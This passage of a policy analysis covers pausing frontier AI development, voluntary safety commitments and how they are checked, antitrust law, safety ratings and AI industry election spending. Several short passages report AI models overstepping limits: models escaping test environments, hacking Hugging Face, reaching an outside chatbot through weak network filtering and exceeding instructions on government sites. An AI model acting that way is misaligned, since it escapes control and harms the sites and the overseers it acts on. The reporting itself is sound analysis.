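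OpenAI moved closer to this position in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that at a staff meeting Sam Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Amodei published his essay the next day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded the replies that came over the following nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

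None of them promised to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting the evaluators. He left limits on the rate of progress to agreements among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they govern.

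Taken at face value, these statements suggest the first game, in which a joint pause is the best result for everyone. Altman also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The executives' fear of falling behind does not show which game they are in, because pausing alone is the worst result in both. The games differ in whether a company would keep racing once all its rivals had stopped, and an executive who would keep racing has a strong reason to hide it.

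The answer may also vary by company. A joint pause preserves the current ranking, which suits the leader. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A company in fourth place might assign a value of 4 to the chance to overtake its paused rivals. The executives also had political reasons to sound cautious. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

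### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses offer some evidence of what rivals do when one company stops. The first came after OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research and said its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

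Anthropic at first saw no need to follow, saying its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some advanced training. Anthropic had its own reason to pause, because a review of more than 141,000 test runs had found three escapes by its models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

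OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September. An AI agent searching for information had exploited weak network filtering to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause also covered the models' internal use with tools, but the public could still use ChatGPT.

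OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

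No rival is known to have stopped training in response, even though the heads of three of them had endorsed a slower pace less than two weeks earlier. But this was a weak test of a conditional pause. OpenAI stopped to repair its own safeguards, and rivals that had not found the same fault had less reason to stop. The pause also ended only six days after it was announced.

The episode provides little evidence about substitution either, because 11 days is too short for many researchers to change jobs, and customers lost no service. Halting training may even free some computing capacity for customers. Earlier that month, OpenAI had closed new sign-ups for its $200 subscription because it was short of capacity.

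Anthropic took a longer step on its own in November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next system until at least January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable ones. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally in February, and Mowshowitz had read its prospectus as meaning that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The delay shows that Anthropic will slow down at least briefly without a deal.

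On the same day, Altman and Brockman published the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The pauses followed incidents or internal safety reviews, and neither company has attributed them to a campaign.

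### Which company activists choose

Michael Lenox and Charles Eesley, in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (2009), studied environmental campaigns against American companies between 1988 and 2003. Activists tended to target large companies and heavy polluters. Under Baron and Diermeier's model, activists should also prefer companies likely to give in. Responsibility for pollution is easier to divide among companies than responsibility for AI risk, but size and responsiveness both make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind likely targets. They are well known, and their leaders share some of the protesters' fears. Most of the office protests of 2025 and 2026 were at these three companies, not at Meta or xAI.

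People who work at these companies can fairly complain that campaigns against them punish openness about risk. A developer that discloses a model's escape or admits that its product is dangerous gives campaigners material to use against it, while a secretive developer does not. If the pressure drives away the careful company's customers or researchers, a less careful rival may take the lead. Other companies may decide to say less about safety.

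Campaigners can reply that pressuring a company that will never change achieves nothing. A responsive company can also set an example that makes it harder for rivals to refuse. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, although agreeing with an essay is much easier than pausing. And a company that leads the field contributes a great deal to the risk, even if it is more careful than its closest rival.

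The complaint is strongest when campaigners demand that one company stop alone. With the gaps assumed above, that would delay the frontier by one month and put a rival in the lead. Asking for a conditional promise is fairer. Once a few companies have made that promise, campaigners gain more by turning to those that refuse, because each additional company can bring a longer delay.

### The reach of advocacy in China

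Campaigners can do little to press a Chinese developer directly. China tightly restricts public protest, and a law in force since 2017 requires foreign nonprofits to find an official sponsor and register with the police before working there. DeepSeek and Moonshot had no public shareholders in early 2026. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, but foreign companies like it are exempt from the American rule on shareholder proposals.

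A boycott outside China would also have limited effect. Several Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. A business that uses a model this way may pay the developer nothing and so have no payments to withhold.

In China, persuasion has achieved more than pressure. Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 to write joint statements on AI risks, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. But Berkowitz saw no sign in China of the September rush to endorse a slowdown. The Chinese government is a more promising target for persuasion than the companies because it could order them to stop. Condon reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, though the agreement commits neither country to slowing down.

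Amodei therefore thinks American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China. He argues that if they slow down more, Chinese projects will pull ahead and endanger national security.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US can slow AI development by more than a few months' research lead would allow, because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power. As AI takes over more research, computing power provides more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so a country with far more of it could move faster when it resumed development.

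One objection discussed in the essay is that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies divided the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project. The advantage also depends on export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. Even so, if the argument is right, measuring the lead in months understates how long American companies could safely pause.

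### Competition law and a joint pause

American companies could violate antitrust law by agreeing with each other to pause AI development. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint pause would resemble an agreement among rivals to limit output, which courts usually rule illegal without weighing its benefits. Companies that violate the act face fines of up to $100 million, their executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

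Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association said protected the public from unsafe work. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be too dangerous. In 1969 American carmakers settled a federal lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. An agreement among AI developers to pause would also slow a technology, but its purpose would be to make the technology safer. The developers would still need a court to accept that distinction.

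The law leaves room for other kinds of cooperation:

- A company may pause independently, even if it hopes that others will follow.
- Rivals may jointly ask the government for a law, and companies that stopped because a national ban or treaty required it would be obeying the law.
- Companies may set up a body to write safety tests, provided that it does not become a cover for restricting competition. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted that Hassabis had proposed a standards body for testing frontier models and that other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

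A conditional pause falls between these and an outright agreement. If three developers each publicly promised to stop when the others did, prosecutors might treat the promises as an agreement. A company that made the promise to protesters, without discussing it with rivals, would have a better defence.

The government can reduce the antitrust risk of coordination among companies. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements that give participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. Amodei described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also proposes combining collective action by developers with government intervention.

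Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks in the meantime. An exemption could help a few large companies coordinate on things other than safety, such as setting prices or keeping out newcomers. A narrower exemption could cover only how long a pause lasts and how to verify it.

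Competition law is an obstacle to a binding joint pause, but it did not stop OpenAI from halting its training in September or Anthropic from delaying its next model in November. Developers that want to go further together probably need help from the US government, but the president has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes".

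## Promises made by companies and how they are checked

When campaigners or governments persuade an AI developer to act more safely, they usually get a voluntary commitment, a safety promise that no law requires. There is no fixed penalty for breaking such a promise, so its value depends on whether outsiders can tell that the company has broken it and can impose consequences.

### Who can hold a company to its word

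| Stage | Who has influence | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Governments and campaigners who negotiate the wording | Insist on a date and a clear definition of success |
| Implementation | Directors, staff and hired auditors | Withhold approval, or report failures internally |
| Reporting | Researchers, raters and journalists | Compare what the company publishes with what it promised |
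| Revision | The board | Refuse the change |
| Breach | Customers, investors, campaigners and sometimes regulators | Publicise it, leave or sue |

Courts have a small role in enforcing these promises. The US Federal Trade Commission can act if a broken promise deceived consumers, and investors can sue over false statements that cost them money. But members of the public cannot enforce a promise to the public at large as a contract. California and New York have passed laws that turn published safety policies into legal duties.

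### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated content, report on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

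In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%.

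| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%.) Some of the high scores mean little. Labelling AI-generated content averaged 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images received full marks. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise the models.

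A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and describing security measures in detail could help a thief. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend more precisely worded commitments and a public progress report at a set time, such as six months after signing.

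### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises, and four others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which the company considered a risk intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The commitments include no penalty for missing the deadline. About 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025. Two of the original signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no full framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

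The best-known dispute over these promises concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. It had told the White House that it would publish such reports for all significant new models, and had agreed in Seoul to be open about how it carried out its safety framework. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. It published a short summary 22 days after the release, and details of its tests for dangerous abilities 34 days after.

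At the end of June, PauseAI supporters held a mock trial of Google outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI then organised an open letter, published in August, in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked for a firm timetable for future reports. Google said it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after release.

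The delay was easy to verify, because anyone could count the days between the model's release and the report. It was harder to show that the delay broke the Seoul commitments, which gave no deadline for reporting on a particular model, and Google could argue about what counted as a release. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a safety summary and a separate report on dangerous abilities at about the same time. The campaign may have contributed to that, but by then California had passed a law requiring developers to publish safety information when they release a new frontier model.

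### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, tying each level of capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which committed the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly. In October 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late and doubled the interval between rounds to six months. In May 2025, the same month it first applied a security standard to a model, it narrowed that standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders.

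Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- It could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before slower studies could finish.
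- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and cared more about competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the problem of substitution, which could leave the developers with the weakest protections setting the pace.

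Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the second, every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has to catch up with their safety measures. The policy contains no such promise for a close race against even one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either situation applies.

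In place of the old rule, the company publishes a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. A further revision in April 2026 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

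Critics objected most to how Anthropic had presented the original promise. One, replying to the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety promises worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, instead objected in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do.

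Formally, Anthropic revised its promise rather than breaking it, and did so before its models reached the levels at which it expected the old rules to become unworkable. But the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when rivals pressed ahead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". People who had joined or defended the company because of the promise had no way to enforce it.

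The dispute returned on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, uses its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its safety pledges, and it concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they included Nobel laureates and the leaders of PauseAI, but also accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Such a divided group could agree on a criticism more easily than on a remedy, and the statement urges people to reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power without setting the company a specific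 task, so nobody can measure whether it has complied.

Twelve days later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model. The statement may not have influenced that decision. The delay ran from November, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), so Anthropic may already have decided on it when the statement came out. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, and that its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Investors evidently did not punish this delay, although a longer one might worry them more.

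Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, much longer than Anthropic's own 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic's promise is precise, but outsiders cannot see whether the company keeps it because it covers internal work.

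### The AI Safety Index

Outside raters try to make many such promises comparable. The Future of Life Institute's latest index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" is about preparing for AI that could escape human control or cause a similar catastrophe.

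| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F | D- |
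| Mistral | F | Not rated | F | F | D- |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of the 2.3 it needed to keep its C+.

The Future of Life Institute credited several companies with improvements. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and models used only inside the company, and Meta's describes its risks in more detail. Both companies, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so the law may have prompted the changes more than the ratings did. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it.

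Ratings may help campaigners more than they directly influence companies. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index that scored technology companies on users' rights. The study drew on interviews with companies and civil society groups, and found that the scores gave social movements clear, newsworthy material.

Raters can grade only what they can find out. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the index does not cover the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. eWeek noted in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. A company can also earn marks by describing a danger well without reducing it, which may be why Anthropic has a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety. Wang and colleagues released a reason for every score they gave, but the institute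 keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check them.

The institute also campaigns. Its chair and its president signed the statement against Anthropic, as did David Krueger, one of the seven graders. That could suggest bias, although the panel had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies. The two judgements are compatible because the highest-ranked company can still be unsafe.

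### What cage-free eggs have that AI safety lacks

Animal welfare groups have had more success with corporate promises. Jamie Harris, who has studied the history of several social movements, offers their campaigns for cage-free eggs as a model for AI safety. Over about ten years, the groups won roughly 3,000 animal welfare policies from food companies. By 2023, almost 1,000 companies had stopped using eggs from caged hens, 88% of those that had promised to do so by the end of 2022.

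These figures come from a funder of the campaigns and measure the number of companies rather than hens. Some of the largest American buyers have lagged. The supermarket chain Kroger replaced its 2025 target with a goal of 70% by 2030. Only about 40% of American laying hens were cage-free in 2024. The 88% is not directly comparable with the 53% average for the White House commitments, which measures published evidence on 30 different points.

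A cage-free promise is much easier to check than an AI developer's promise of "adequate" safeguards. An inspector can see whether a barn has cages, and a company can count the eggs it buys from cage-free barns. The promise has a deadline, and published standards define "cage-free". Keeping it adds a limited expense, because the company pays somewhat more for one ingredient and its rivals can do the same. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a moderate campaign can threaten a company with more harm than that expense. An AI developer has to decide what counts as adequate, using tests that Anthropic itself finds inconclusive, and it may fear that keeping its promise will make it lose the race.

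A numerical promise helps only if outsiders can see whether the company has kept it. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following year that the research team had never received that much. OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power, so outsiders had to learn of the shortfall from former insiders.

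Animal campaigners also won promises from companies before anyone knew the right standard. Scientists were still comparing chicken breeds when campaigners asked companies to buy healthier ones, so companies agreed to use whichever breeds a named certifier later approved. An AI developer could similarly promise to run whatever safety tests an independent body chose and to publish the results on the day it released a model. Campaigners would then need to check only whether the results appeared on time, but they would first need a body that both they and the developers trusted.

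## Industry money and legal action against safety advocates

AI companies can revise a voluntary commitment that becomes inconvenient but not a law, so they and their investors have a strong reason to influence who writes the laws, as the utilities did when they outspent supporters of California's Proposition 15. They have paid for election advertising and lobbied officials. OpenAI has also used a lawsuit to demand documents from nonprofits that criticised it.

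### How a super PAC works

In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election. That limit does not apply to donations to super PACs, because two court decisions in 2010 lifted most restrictions on political spending that is independent of candidates. Individuals, companies, unions and other committees can give to a super PAC, which can buy television advertisements, leaflets and text messages. Companies with federal contracts may not give to one, but their executives may give their own money.

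Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the reports don't always show where the money came from or where it ended up. A "social welfare" nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so when it gives to a super PAC, the records show only the nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that two AI super PACs had sent over 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

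A super PAC can influence a legislator without spending anything. Suppose a state legislator has a 60% chance of winning a seat in Congress, and a $10 million advertising campaign would cut that to 40%. If sponsoring an AI bill carries a one in four chance of provoking the campaign, sponsorship lowers the legislator's chance of winning by five percentage points on average. A group with $10 million can afford only one such campaign, but it can threaten every potential sponsor by promising to attack the most prominent one, since no legislator will want to be that sponsor.

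Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, described the AI super PACs' strategies as partly a signal to other politicians (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The threat to those politicians is weaker if an attack wins its target sympathy or brings in a wealthy defender.

### The main networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised backing. Stan (2026) explained in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million between them. The group funds one super PAC that supports Democrats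 and another that supports Republicans.

Published figures for the Leading the Future network's income vary widely. The network announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million, which may include pledges. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts its main donors' gifts at $125 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that uses FEC filings, shows $80.8 million. The lowest figure fits the accounts best. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, so if it had received $125 million, it would have had about $73 million left. But the whole network reported only $34 million in cash in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The $125 million probably counts the venture firm's gifts twice, once under the firm's name and once under its founders' names.

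Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, was founded a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its nonprofit parent, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That condition is hard for outsiders to check, and the nonprofit can still spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's employees also gave about $3.2 million directly to a Public First super PAC. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $1 million from Dario Amodei and $400,000 from Jan Leike, the researcher who left OpenAI over its safety priorities.

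Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state politics. By late June 2026, two of them together held $65 million and had spent none of it, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

| Network | Main known donors | Raised | Spent on races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $80.8 million | $37.3 million (November) |
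| Public First | Anthropic and its staff; others undisclosed | More than $80 million, by its own account (June) | $23.3 million (October) |
| Meta's committees | Meta | At least $65 million | $1.9 million (June) |

AI super PACs of all kinds, including some smaller ones, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

Brockman had been expected to give Leading the Future another $25 million. By October he had told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to do so, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The QuitGPT boycott had demanded that OpenAI's executives stop such donations. It is hard to know how much the boycott contributed, because he changed his mind seven months after it peaked, when AI money had also become unpopular with voters.

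### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. On 16 November 2025, while running for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, he learned that Leading the Future had made him its main target. According to Bores (2026), three weeks later the group promised to spend at least $10 million against him.

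The attack advertisements avoided the subject of AI safety. An early one claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building technology for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, while working at the data company Palantir. His campaign sent a legal letter calling the claims "false and defamatory", according to City & State (2026). Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials during a break in a televised debate were about Bores. One described him as "bought and sold" by corporate interests, and the other two defended him.

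Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores. Three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that Public First supplied $13.2 million of that, more than half of its election spending by October. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg funded $10 million of support for Micah Lasher, a rival candidate whom the AI groups mostly ignored.

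Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026 with 39% of the vote, about four points ahead of Bores. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Both sides saw some benefit in the result. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, its target, and its co-founder Josh Vlasto said it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, argued that the attack had backfired, because Bores had been polling in single digits before it began. Bores said the race had brought a minor issue to the forefront of politics. Kovacevich thought neither side had got what it wanted, because the winner supported regulation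 but Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of it.

Calvin's argument is plausible but hard to confirm. Little-known candidates often poll in single digits at first and rise once voters hear of them, and $19 million of favourable advertising would have helped Bores even if nobody had attacked him. The result was a mixed warning to other legislators, who saw a sponsor of an AI law lose a race for Congress but also saw that an attack could attract more than twice as much money in the target's defence.

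The threat may have had more effect before the primary. Leading the Future named Bores as its target in November 2025. The next month, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, but only after lawmakers had agreed to weaken it. Technology companies had been lobbying against the bill since the spring, however, so Hochul might have asked for the changes anyway.

### The November results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, at $5.2 million over the whole cycle. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

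The table shows some of the competitive races that AI groups entered. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The groups spent some of their money on the primaries.

| Race | AI group's spending | November result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Graham | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout | Lost |
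| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts | Won |

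Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that belongs to neither of the two main networks. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although its own side also lost some races. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Republicans in general had a bad year and Democrats won control of Congress. Both networks had backed Republicans, and most of the ones in the closest races lost.

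The advertisements also make it hard to read the results as a vote on AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Both networks praised Donald Trump to some voters and attacked him to others.

### Why a win rate does not measure influence

A super PAC can raise its win rate by spending small sums on candidates who are certain to win. If it spends $10,000 on each of 90 such candidates and $5 million on each of ten who lose, its win rate is 90%, even though it spent 98% of its money on losing candidates.

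Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, was the model for Leading the Future. It claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million supported losing campaigns.

Money spent on a candidate who is certain to win may still buy something, such as gratitude or a meeting. A group that loses most of its races can still have great influence if legislators drop their bills to avoid becoming its next target. Nobody counts the bills that legislators decide not to introduce. White argued that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress came from fear, and that their losses had reduced it. AI groups probably face the same problem, although Leading the Future still has just over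 $20 million and could raise more.

### The attempt to override state laws

The industry's main legislative goal has been preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state or local rules on the same matter. Developers say different rules in each state would be expensive and confusing. Preemption could cancel safety advocates' victories in several states at once, especially if the federal law set weak standards or none.

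In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes. Many state officials, including Republicans, objected, and a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

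Supporters tried again that autumn, proposing to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and asked officials to draft a national law. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the effect of this one depends on judges and Congress.

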